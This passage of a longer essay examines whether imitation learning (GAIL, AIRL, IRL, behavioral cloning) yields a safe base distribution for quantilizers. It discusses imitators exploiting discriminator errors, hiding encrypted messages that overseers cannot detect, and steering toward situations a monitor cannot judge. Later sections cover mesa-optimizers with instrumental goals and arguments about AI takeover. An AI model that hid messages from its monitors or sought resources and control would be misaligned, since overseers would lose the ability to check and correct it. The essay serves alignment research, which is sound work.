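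In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares the game to an early IRL algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. One step of the algorithm, corresponding to Eva, finds a reward function that separates the expert from every policy found so far. The next step, corresponding to Arthur, trains a new policy on that reward. Christiano prefers to call the reward function a classifier, and argues that the method will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that its features can measure. On this view, reinforcement learning is just a way to produce an imitation.

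### A catastrophe would identify the machine

Christiano adds a second reason for reassurance. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it can treat that action as a sign that Arthur took it. This gives Arthur an incentive to avoid catastrophes, even though nobody has listed them or written a penalty for them.

The reward formulas show how strong this incentive is. Suppose people take some disastrous action once in a million times and the imitator takes it once in a thousand. An optimal discriminator gives the action a D of about 0.001. The GAIL reward for it is about 0.001, compared with 0.69 for an action that the imitator takes as often as people do. The AIRL reward is −6.9, compared with 0. Under both formulas, training lowers the action's probability until it reaches the human rate.

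But the disaster is rare even for this imitator, so eliminating it would raise the average GAIL reward by only about 0.0007. Training noise could easily hide an improvement that small. With the AIRL formula, the increase would be about ten times as large.

Christiano also suggests rejecting any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's. If Eva were an optimal discriminator, rejecting actions with a D below one third would leave only those that Arthur takes at most twice as often as people do. A quantilizer needs this kind of limit from its base distribution. The limit holds as long as the filter rejects few actions, but rejecting many makes the remaining ones much more probable.

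### Nothing left to gain at equilibrium

When the imitator matches the human frequencies exactly, an optimal discriminator's reward is constant, so in episodes of equal length every action leads to the same total reward. The policy gradient is the average of ∇log π(a|s) times that total. The average of ∇log π(a|s) is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so the expected policy update is also zero.

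Before training reaches this point, the imitator still can't beat the human score for long. With an optimal, up-to-date discriminator, the average GAIL reward is:

E_m[log(1 + h/m)] ≤ log E_m[1 + h/m] ≤ log 2 ≈ 0.69

The first step holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Only a perfect match reaches the upper limit. In the T-junction example, the imitator's average reward was 0.59 in the first round and 0.65 in the second. Exploiting the reward, for example by always turning left, works only while the discriminator is out of date.

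Christiano recommends training Eva against all of Arthur's past strategies, because training against only the latest one can make the two cycle, as when the imitator keeps alternating between left and right at the T-junction. If the discriminator is trained against both strategies, the imitator has to mix them, and the mixture that most resembles human drivers is 70% left and 30% right.

The equilibrium argument covers only behavior that humans or the imitator produce. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined anywhere else, but a real network still outputs some number there. If that number is above one half, an imitator that happens to reach that region can earn more reward than a human would, until the discriminator learns from the new data.

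Training may also fail to converge. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, modeled GAIL's training with differential equations. They proved that, with the entropy bonus, the policy drifts away from the demonstrator's even if the two start out identical and data and model capacity are unlimited. Setting the bonus to zero makes an exact match an equilibrium, but they consider the bonus essential for exploration and preventing overfitting. The drift is towards more varied behavior, and in the T-junction example a small bonus caused only a small error. GAIL's training also oscillates in practice. Luo and colleagues reduced the oscillation by adding a stabilizing term to the objective, and the resulting policies matched the demonstrator's distribution more closely on simulated control tasks.

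### Reinforcement learning as fitting a distribution

People often associate reinforcement learning with finding the single best action, but some versions of it fit a distribution instead. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyzed the objective that developers commonly use to train chatbots from human feedback:

E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π, π₀)

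Here r(x) is the reward for an output x, π₀ is the original language model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is:

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from π to π*. In Bayesian terms, π₀ is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

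Suppose a model gives a plain answer (reward 0) with probability 0.9 and a joke (reward 1) with probability 0.1. With β = 0.5, the target is 55% plain answers and 45% jokes. Without the penalty, it would be 100% jokes.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that reinforcement learning without the KL term makes language models degenerate, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They therefore credit the success of reinforcement learning with a KL term to distribution matching. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's complete trajectories, which is the level at which a quantilizer compares plans. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines how to use predictive models safely, accepts the result but notes that it describes what training converges to. In practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result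 as stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance.

A model can be trained to match a distribution that isn't the human one. In the example, jokes became 4.5 times as common as in the original model, so a base distribution trained this way would put extra probability on high-scoring outputs. Adversarial imitation differs because its intended target is the human distribution. Its reward also changes as the policy changes, so Korbak, Perez and Buckley's result doesn't automatically apply.

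### How far this carries over to a changing discriminator

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes fixed rewards from rewards that depend on the policy. With a policy-dependent reward, the gradient of the average reward has an extra term, because changing the policy also changes the reward. This term is zero for the KL penalty but not for some other distribution-matching methods, and those methods cannot be described as maximizing an average reward.

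An optimal discriminator's reward depends on the policy through m, the imitator's frequencies. With the AIRL formula, log(h/m), the extra term is zero for the same reason as with the KL penalty. The objective is then the KL-penalized one with r = log h, β = 1 and a uniform π₀, and its target is h, the human distribution. With the GAIL formula, the extra term is not zero, but the policy update omits it because it treats the discriminator as fixed. The rest of the gradient points in the direction that lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence fastest. So with an optimal discriminator, a small reinforcement learning step under either formula moves the policy towards the human distribution.

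Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe both algorithms as minimizing a divergence between occupancy measures. *f-IRL* (2020) argues, however, that this is true of the AIRL reward only with an ordinary discriminator, not with the special one in the original AIRL algorithm.

The resemblance to KL-penalized training is weaker when the discriminator is wrong. The update rule in the T-junction example, which multiplied each probability by the exponential of its reward, is the formula for π* with β = 1 and the previous round's policy as π₀. Each round therefore has a definite target distribution, but π₀ changes from round to round. Suppose the discriminator scores one action 0.1 too high relative to another, and retraining never corrects the error. The error then multiplies the odds of the first action against the second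 by e^0.1 every round, or by about 22,000 over 100 rounds. With a fixed π₀ and β = 1, the same error would raise the odds by only about 11%, however long training lasted.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley take the reward model as given and acknowledge that language models can exploit its errors. Their result shows that reinforcement learning need not produce a maximizer, but not that a learned reward leads to the human distribution.

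### What the argument requires

Eva has to detect the differences that matter. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content, which would train an imitator to produce grammatical answers that may be wrong. Such an imitator could reach a stable equilibrium with a constant reward and still imitate a human poorly. Even a capable discriminator could miss subtler differences.

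The variety of an imitator's plans is also hard to check. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator of limited size cannot distinguish a distribution from a large enough random sample of it. An imitator could therefore pass the discriminator's test by replaying a fixed sample of human plans. This is fairly safe, because a random sample of human plans has the same expected cost as the human distribution. But it may make a quantilizer less useful, because the sample is likely to lack the rare plans that solve hard tasks.

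The imitator also needs enough demonstrations. A plan that people carry out one time in a million will probably not appear among 1,000 recordings. A discriminator that memorized the recordings could then classify any plan not among them as the imitator's, even one that a person might well have produced.

Finally, the imitator must be capable of human behavior. If it falls somewhat short, the type of error matters. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that minimizing the KL divergence from imitator to human tends to concentrate the imitator on some of the things people do. Minimizing the opposite divergence, as cloning does, tends to spread it over all of them. An imitator that reproduced only the most common half of human behavior, in the right proportions, would have a density ratio of 2 on everything it did, so a quantilizer using it as a base would have at most twice the usual limit on expected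 cost. The argument is weaker if the imitator cannot produce anything that passes as human.

### When the discriminator always wins

Taylor and colleagues argue that an AI system may be far better at telling examples apart than at producing indistinguishable ones. They imagine a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples. If it lacks the exact shades of paint used on the originals, a good discriminator can identify every screwdriver it makes by color. The same problem could arise with human behavior. They suggest that to imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering. Christiano agrees that imitation is often harder than achieving the goal directly, and calls this the key problem with mimicry.

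In this situation, the discriminator's reward never becomes constant. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not help either, because it is at its maximum whenever the two distributions do not overlap. By this measure, a safe screwdriver and a dangerous one are equally far from the originals if both are the wrong shade.

The argument about catastrophes also fails. If Eva can already identify Arthur by some harmless detail, a catastrophe gives her no further evidence, and Arthur loses nothing by causing one. Rejecting every action that is probably Arthur's would still be safe, but Arthur could then do nothing.

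Real discriminators usually give some failures higher scores than others, so the imitator still has something to optimize. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star that the AI player can't learn to collect. The discriminator may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. An AI player trained against it may chase stars and finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Optimizing a reward for resemblance to a human can therefore make the player behave less like one.

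### Making human behavior easier to imitate

Christiano's solution is for the human to change as well, which is why Hugh tries to pass for Arthur. In the video game, Hugh examines Eva's rule, stops collecting stars and plays for points in other ways. Eva then has to find a new difference, and the process repeats. Similarly, the screwdriver makers could switch to paints that the AI system has. Christiano thinks a milder version already happens, because researchers choose tasks that can be done in ways their systems can imitate.

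The process works only if Hugh and Arthur can both do the task in a way that keeps Eva from telling them apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, no such way exists. The resulting system can therefore be much less capable than either of them. Hugh also has to understand what distinguishes him from Arthur, so Eva must provide detailed feedback, use a transparent model or explain its judgments.

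Hugh may need AI assistance too. Christiano suggests that he could direct an AI-controlled character with simple instructions, or use gradient descent to find a path close to his own that fools Eva. The second option optimizes the demonstrations against the discriminator, so the optimization may no longer come entirely from Hugh's decisions.

For a quantilizer, this solution requires new demonstrations, since nobody can change old taxi logs or web text. It also replaces the base distribution with the behavior of people who are trying to be easy to imitate. Evidence that people ordinarily cause few disasters may not apply to them. For example, a surgeon who uses only movements that a robot can copy might make more mistakes than usual, and a 0.01-quantilizer could make those mistakes up to 100 times as likely.

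## The view that the imitator optimizes a flawed measure of resemblance

Christiano's argument treats the discriminator's score as a measure of how human the imitator's behavior is. A real discriminator only approximates that measure, as does a reward that IRL infers from limited demonstrations. Reinforcement learning raises the score by any available means, including exploiting its errors. On this view, training optimizes something other than resemblance, and a quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base samples from plans that an optimizer has already favored. The equilibrium argument does not rule this out, because it assumes an optimal discriminator. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that GAIL does not even guarantee that the demonstrator's trajectories score highest under the learned reward.

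### Differences that the discriminator cannot detect

Taylor's objection appears in *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. In the article's example, people are asked for a picture of a cat drawing and send an ordinary photo of one. The imitator sends photos that look the same but contain hidden messages. If the discriminator cannot detect the messages, it cannot tell the two sets of photos apart, and the imitator gets a perfect score.

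In a version by Taylor and colleagues, the imitator encrypts its message with a third party's public key and writes it in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would otherwise be random. Without the private key, the discriminator has no effective way to distinguish the message from noise, even if it is more intelligent than the imitator. By contrast, a discriminator that understands grammar but not content has a flaw that better training could fix. Plagiarism falls somewhere between these cases. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that lightly rewrites an existing novel. Anyone who compared the two books would notice, but finding the original is much harder than copying it.

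Outputs that the discriminator cannot tell apart get the same reward. Arbital's *Informed oversight* makes this point about an overseer who has to score cat pictures: if the overseer cannot tell which ones contain messages, all of them must get the same score. Training can therefore control how often the imitator produces pictures of a certain appearance, but not how many of those contain a message. For a plan x, let g be everything about the plan that the discriminator can detect. If the imitator matches the human frequency of every g, the density ratio is:

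m(x)/h(x) = m(x|g)/h(x|g)

The reward does not limit the right-hand side. Suppose one in a million human plans with a certain appearance is harmful. If half of the imitator's plans with that appearance are harmful, each harmful plan is on average 500,000 times as likely as it should be, but the imitator gets the same reward as if it had copied people perfectly.

However, the lack of pressure against hidden messages doesn't create pressure to send them, and an imitator with no reason to send them would probably fill the low-order bits with ordinary noise. The objection is stronger when something else favors the undetected behavior. For example, copying a novel may be easier to learn than writing one. Developers may also add a task reward, as they do for humanoid robots. If that reward slightly favors undetected behavior, the effect can accumulate over many rounds of training because nothing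 counteracts it. The imitator might also have goals of its own, though that requires a separate argument.

Arbital's article on training imitators compares the adversarial method with what it calls retrodiction, which scores a model by the log probability it gives to the human's actual answer. Behavioral cloning uses the same kind of score. If a model puts half its probability on pictures with hidden messages, only half remains for the pictures people make. This lowers its score by log 2, or about 0.69, per picture, without a discriminator having to find the messages. The protection is weak for rare errors, though, since a model that hides a message in one picture in a thousand loses only about 0.001 per picture.

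The adversarial method is better than log probability at revealing some failures. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given, a discriminator can check the imitator's grid and catch every mistake, whereas a log probability does not show how badly a model does in absolute terms. Discriminators can also err by responding to details irrelevant to the task, a problem that *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) tries to correct.

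### Steering toward ambiguous situations

Adversarial imitation credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an imitator can raise its score by changing which situations it gets into. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that the ratio behind an optimal discriminator's output has two factors:

h(s,a)/m(s,a) = [π_human(a|s)/π(a|s)] × [frequency of s for humans / frequency of s for the imitator]

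One factor compares what the human and the imitator do in a situation, and the other compares how often they reach that situation. Baram and colleagues conclude that an efficient learner must consider how its actions affect future states. This usually helps, as with the car that returns to its lane. But an imitator that behaves recognizably unlike a person in some situations can also gain by avoiding those situations.

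Suppose a driver reaches a fork and takes either an open road or a tunnel. The discriminator judges video of the driving after the fork, and the tunnel is so dark that all driving in it looks the same. People take the tunnel on 1% of trips, and at first so does the imitator. On the open road, the imitator always brakes jerkily, as only one in five human drivers does.

Under the GAIL formula, log(1 + h/m), the reward is 0.69 in the tunnel, where h/m is 1, and 0.18 on the open road, where h/m is 0.2. Reinforcement learning credits the choice at the fork with the reward that follows, so an imitator trained against this fixed discriminator would eventually take the tunnel every time.

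Retraining reduces the gain. Once the imitator always takes the tunnel, most videos of the tunnel show the imitator, h/m there drops to 0.01, and the reward drops to about 0.01. The open road becomes more rewarding, and some drivers have to move back to it for training to settle. With small updates and an up-to-date discriminator, the two roads earn the same reward when the imitator takes the tunnel with a probability p such that 0.01/p = 0.198/(1 − p), which gives p = 4.8%. The outcome depends on how well the imitator can drive and on what the discriminator compares:

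| Imitator's driving on the open road | What the discriminator compares | Trips through the tunnel | Density ratio in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to people's | Driving and choice of road | 1% | 1 |
| Like one driver in five | Driving and choice of road | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| Like no human driver | Driving and choice of road | 100% | 100 |
| Like one driver in five | Driving on each road separately | 100% | 100 |

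Retraining removes the gain completely only in the first case. In the second, the imitator ends up with the roughly 21% of the human distribution that it can reproduce, and everything it does is 4.8 times as common as among people, which is a fairly mild distortion. In the third, even the tiny reward in the tunnel is higher than the zero reward on the open road.

The last row could arise if developers trained the discriminator on equal numbers of human and imitator videos from each road. The training data would then contain no information about how often the imitator takes the tunnel. The rewards would stay at 0.69 and 0.18 however often developers retrained the discriminator, and the imitator would always take the tunnel.

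A preference for tunnels may be harmless, but other ambiguous situations are not. For example, most drivers brake as hard as they can in the last second before a collision, so an imitator might be hard to identify then. A discriminator that also compared how often collisions occur would discourage the imitator from causing them, but only if the imitator could earn a reward some other way.

Similar incentives exist outside imitation learning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a content recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks and could raise its score by changing which users it serves. The paper calls such an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it did not exist, and warns that a change in the training method can reveal it. Behavioral cloning's training objective contains no incentive to steer because it gives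 no credit for later states, whereas the adversarial imitation objective does contain one.

### Planning with a recovered reward

GAIL uses its learned reward only during training, but an IRL system can keep the reward and use it to plan after deployment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites work that infers rewards from expert demonstrations and uses them to guide self-driving vehicles in new environments. One of the original arguments for IRL was that a reward function often describes behavior more compactly than a policy does. If such a planner generates a quantilizer's base distribution, the distribution is an optimizer's output by construction.

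Suppose the planner uses the exponential weighting of maximum-entropy IRL. There are a thousand ordinary plans with a learned reward of 5 each, and one plan that nobody demonstrated, to which the learned reward mistakenly gives 12. The weights are:

Ordinary plans: 1,000 × e⁵ ≈ 148,000

Undemonstrated plan: e¹² ≈ 163,000

The undemonstrated plan gets about 52% of the probability, because its seven-point lead makes it e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely as each of the thousand ordinary plans. Doubling all the rewards makes the planner favor high scores more strongly and raises the plan's share to 99.9%, while halving them lowers it to 3%.

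At a base probability of 52%, the 1/q ceiling doesn't limit how often a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can choose this plan. If the utility function also ranks the plan highest, the quantilizer chooses it every time, no matter how rarely people would.

Maximum-entropy training would normally correct this error if the plan were available during training, because the model would choose the plan far more often than people do. The error can persist if the training planner never finds the plan, or if the plan becomes possible only in a new environment. A discriminator that stops learning at deployment has the same weakness, but the weakness matters less if the system no longer searches for plans that score well.

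Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward learned in one environment has no general guarantee of working in another. Suppose that in the training environment, an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of zero for both outcomes explains the demonstrations exactly as well as +1,000 for A and −1,000 for B, since the average is zero either way. If A's probability is 51% in the new environment, the action's expected reward under the second function is +20, which is enough to dominate an exponential weighting. For the standard IRL models, they prove that the rewards consistent with the demonstrations can differ as much as the paper's distance measure allows, even if the environments differ in only one state or the system discounts future rewards slightly differently.

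These worst-case results show that the demonstrations cannot rule out a bad reward, but not that an algorithm will learn one. An algorithm restricted to simpler rewards might avoid the problem if the true reward is one of them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports a proof that demonstrations from several environments can guarantee transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, which roughly means that their dynamics differ enough.

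Another source of error is confusion between what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means to something else. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), common methods of reward learning tend to give a high reward to states from which a person expects to benefit later, even if those states bring no benefit themselves. For example, if people often stop for fuel on long trips, the learned reward may favor filling stations, and a planner might drive from one to the next without ever reaching the destination. The paper constructs an environment in which even slight confusion between means and ends leads to very bad outcomes when a system optimizes the learned reward. This is particularly worrying for a quantilizer's base distribution because money and access to resources are useful for many ends, and a planner rewarded for them as ends in themselves would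 seek more of them than people do.

Some methods are intended to improve on the demonstrator. Christiano argued that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would never outperform the demonstrator, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a later game-theoretic version, by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, can find a policy that does. Such a policy may be an advantage in a robot, but it is no longer a sample of human behavior.

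### Humans as imperfect maximizers

Taylor and colleagues doubt that IRL will scale safely, because it assumes that demonstrators are optimizing a reward function. They note that people are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent and immoral. Most IRL algorithms allow for some mistakes. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q*), where Q* is the best total reward obtainable after the action and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The model treats mistakes as random noise, but many human errors are systematic.

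Whether this matters depends on how a system uses the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using IRL to imitate someone and using it to find out what they want. For imitation, the reward need not reflect the person's real intentions, as long as it helps reproduce the behavior. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, so IRL can represent a bad habit as a preference. For example, if a smoker keeps failing to quit, IRL can explain the behavior with a reward for smoking. In the original environment, the imitator would smoke about as often as the person. If it planned with the same reward in a new environment, it might find ways to smoke far more.

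*Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the problem with a person in a simulated grid who looks at most four steps ahead, notices only the nearer of two rewards, and goes to it. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearer reward can't be much worse than the distant one. In tests on random environments and a driving task, accuracy differed between types of irrationality when the algorithm knew the correct type. The errors from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality were much larger than those differences.

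Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an arbitrarily small mistake about the person's discount rate, or about how the environment works, can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. Such mistakes are hard to avoid, since estimates of human discount rates vary widely. A mistake about β is an exception, because it only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Rescaling still matters if the planner uses a different β from the one assumed during learning, as the earlier example of doubling the rewards shows.

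Small errors in the observed behavior can also lead IRL to infer the wrong preference. Suppose a commuter slightly prefers the coast road and takes it on 51% of trips, but the recordings show 49%, so IRL infers the opposite preference. A planner that maximizes the learned reward would always take the wrong road, while one that reproduces the commuter's randomness would take the coast road on 49% of trips, close to the true 51%. Skalse and Abate chose their distance measure to reflect whether one reward can safely be optimized in place of another, so their results are most worrying for base distributions that come from strong planners.

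Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report more encouraging results in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that an adversary can choose small biases in the human model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. But they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and they checked their conclusions on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that these assumptions include a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and a technical condition that may not usually hold. They also argue that two rewards can be close by the measure Hong and colleagues use and still rank policies in opposite orders. Errors can therefore be arbitrarily large in the worst case, and their typical size remains uncertain. Evidence that they are usually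 small would not be enough for a quantilizer's guarantee, which needs a bound on the error.

Researchers have tried to make the human model more realistic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, so it can handle demonstrators who are still learning the task. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that slightly underestimating a demonstrator's rationality worked better than overestimating it, especially when data were scarce. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that when an algorithm learns the human model and the reward together from the same data, favoring the simplest joint explanation always admits degenerate solutions. For example, the algorithm can explain the same behavior as the perfect pursuit of one goal or the flawed pursuit of another.

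### Selecting plans twice

Adversarial training selects the base distribution's plans for looking human, and the quantilizer then selects among them by utility. Training tends to remove errors that the discriminator can detect, so most of the remaining errors are ones it can't. The utility function ranks plans by a different criterion, which may depend on what the discriminator missed. Suppose a cat picture contains a hidden instruction for an accomplice to buy it at a very high price. The instruction doesn't affect the discriminator's score, but a utility function that measures sales revenue would rank the picture near the top.

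The initial error can be very small. Suppose 0.1% of an imitator's plans are ones that no human would produce, and the rest follow the human distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the imitator's distribution and the human one is then about 0.00035, or one two-thousandth of its maximum. But if the utility function ranks the plans no human would produce highest, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses one of them 10% of the time.

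*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar concern about language models that learn by predicting human text. As a quantilizer selects harder, it becomes more likely to find an output that no person would have written, such as one from a deceptive AI system posing as a brilliant biologist. Selection by utility can therefore favor errors in a cloned base too. With an adversarial base, the surviving errors have also passed a test for looking human, so a person who reviews the chosen plan may miss them as well.

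The reply is that selection for looking human is harmless if it succeeds. If the imitator's distribution over complete plans equals the human distribution, the amount of optimization used to produce it doesn't matter, and only the quantilizer's own selection changes the probabilities. Partial success can also be enough, since a base whose density ratio to the human distribution never exceeds 4.8 raises the quantilizer's ceiling by only that factor. A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expects the statistical effect of filtering to matter less than whether the training distribution was safe.

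This reply works only if the imitator matches people on the plans the quantilizer might select. At q = 0.01, those are the top 1% by utility, so even an excellent match on the other 99% provides no protection. The discriminator's training objective averages over all plans and gives the top 1% no special weight.

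## The view that any competent imitator contains an optimizer

Most objections to adversarial imitation so far concern errors in the learned reward, which a better discriminator could reduce. Another objection applies even with a perfect discriminator, and also to behavioral cloning. People plan, so a system that reproduces their behavior in unfamiliar situations probably has to plan as well. On this view, the optimization in the base distribution comes from the demonstrators, and the training method matters much less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues similarly that a language model that learns to continue human writing imitates agents with goals, because humans are such agents. It adds that the model imitates every kind of person in its training text, and that ensuring it behaves well in all contexts is an open problem.

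An exact copy of a human planner would be as safe a base distribution as the human, but a copy that plans competently and has different goals, or plans over a different time horizon, might not be.

### Mesa-optimizers and the conditions that favor them

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches over options. It calls the objective that guides this search the model's "mesa-objective".

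The definition concerns a system's internal workings, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Behavior alone therefore can't show whether an imitator is a mesa-optimizer, which is why some researchers look for planning inside networks.

Training selects a model by its outputs, so the mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Its training score would be the same whether it had learned to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skillfully find the furniture.

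They expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely when a model has to handle many different situations. Their reasoning uses a simple model of "optimization power", measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend some of them on finding an algorithm that does x bits of search whenever it runs, at a cost of f(x) bits. It divides the rest among the situations, so the total for each one is:

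(P − f(x))/N + x

The search term is not divided by N, because a search algorithm can apply all its power to whichever situation arises. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x²:

| Number of situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

In a model by Hubinger and colleagues, training can write most of the right behavior directly into the network when there are 10 situations to handle, but with 100 it does best to devote all its optimization power to search. They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it shows why a broad imitator might plan when a narrow one would not.

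Several other conditions favor search. A preference for simple models does, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than a long list of turns. Large networks and networks with memory have more capacity for search. Predicting people may also require a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives for choosing one thing over another. But restricting the range of tasks or penalizing long computations should make search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues mostly discuss reinforcement learning, but they think mesa-optimizers could plausibly appear in generative adversarial networks too. They describe their work as speculative, and wrote in 2019 that the conditions for mesa-optimization were very poorly understood.

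### Krueger's argument

Imitating people across many tasks meets most of these conditions. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that it is therefore especially likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, even with behavioral cloning. A flexible model biased toward simple explanations should approximate the process behind human decisions, which involves planning. But the model probably won't recover that process exactly, so it may implement a planner that is not aligned with human interests and that has instrumental goals, such as acquiring money or computing power, which help with almost any aim.

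Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead. An imitator might learn to plan in the same way but without the limit. Suppose the person looks ten steps ahead and every recorded task takes fewer than ten steps. "Look ten steps ahead" and "look ahead to the end" then predict the same actions, and the second rule is slightly simpler. The difference appears only when the imitator is given a longer task, such as one that takes a thousand steps.

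In a later comment, Krueger explained that the main concern is superhuman planning, not roughly human planning towards a slightly wrong goal. Krueger thinks superhuman planning is simpler than human planning under most reasonable preferences for simplicity. A description of human planning must include both the search and everything that limits it, such as habits, fatigue and forgetting.

For a quantilizer, errors of this kind are worse than random ones. If an imitator produces an incoherent plan that achieves nothing, the utility function ranks it near the bottom and the quantilizer discards it. But a plan from a planner with no horizon limit may achieve the stated goal better than any human plan would. It then ranks at the top, where the quantilizer makes even rare errors much more common.

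Krueger is unsure how much the problem matters. Small mistakes in imitation may be harmless, and developers could restrict the model to forms that cannot plan. That restriction would probably make a quantilizer much less useful, since people often solve hard tasks by planning.

### Whether a copy of a goal-directed person is goal-directed

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, offered imitation learning as one way to build an agent that is not goal-directed. A commenter objected that if the person it imitates is goal-directed, the imitator has to become goal-directed too, because it can't otherwise predict what the person would do in a new situation. An imitator that can't handle new situations would be more like a tool than an agent.

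Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed, so a copy of one would be too. Shah also thought that a goal an assistant borrows from a person differs in kind from a goal of its own. If the assistant switches projects when the person does, it was never really pursuing the first project. It would have no reason to protect that project against the person's change of mind, whereas an agent with its own fixed goal would.

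Another participant asked what would make the assistant switch. Shah had been thinking of a system that keeps learning from the person after deployment. Shah agreed that a network that stops learning would probably continue with the old goal, unless it had also learned how the person decides to change goals. A quantilizer's base distribution would often be a network that has stopped learning, so the more reassuring part of Shah's reply, about systems that keep learning, may not apply to it.

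Another argument from the discussion is that a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own goals, while an imitator that becomes more capable should only get better at imitating the original, less capable person. This would be a real difference between an imitator and an ordinary goal-directed agent, because more computing power would bring the imitator closer to the human distribution.

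The argument works well for behavioral cloning because a larger cloned model better predicts the same recordings. For adversarial imitation, it holds only if the discriminator improves too. A stronger policy can raise its score against an accurate discriminator only by resembling people more closely, but if the discriminator is weak, the policy may get better at exploiting its mistakes. The participant who made the argument also excluded IRL, because it can try to correct the demonstrator's errors. A more powerful planner working from a recovered reward does get better at obtaining that reward.

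### Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger

The most detailed response to arguments of this type is *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). Cohen and Hutter ask whether a very capable supervised learner trained to imitate humans would take control of humanity and then cause or allow extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did, so an imitator that did these things would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person. They conclude that anyone who predicts this outcome needs a rigorous argument, and they try to rebut six attempts at one.

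They argue, against Krueger, that a learner capable of taking over the world should also be able to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. They accept that this would not reassure anyone about a reinforcement learner, which might understand what people want and still choose whatever earns the most reward. But a supervised imitator's only task is to predict what the person does.

The data should then rule out the optimal planner, even if it is much simpler. Suppose the human planner takes 50 more bits to describe, so a preference for simplicity makes it 2⁵⁰ times less likely at the start. Suppose also that, whenever the two planners would act differently, the recorded action has probability 0.5 under the human planner and 0.01 under the optimal one. Each of these decisions shifts the odds by a factor of 50 towards the human planner. Nine of them cancel the initial disadvantage,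 because 50⁹ is larger than 2⁵⁰.

This counts only decisions on which the two planners differ. Cohen and Hutter allow that in some contexts every recorded action might be optimal, but a model that plans optimally in those contexts and like a human everywhere else would be a cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset. They add that no recorded action is optimal in the alarming sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but does not first take over the world to make sure the paper succeeds.

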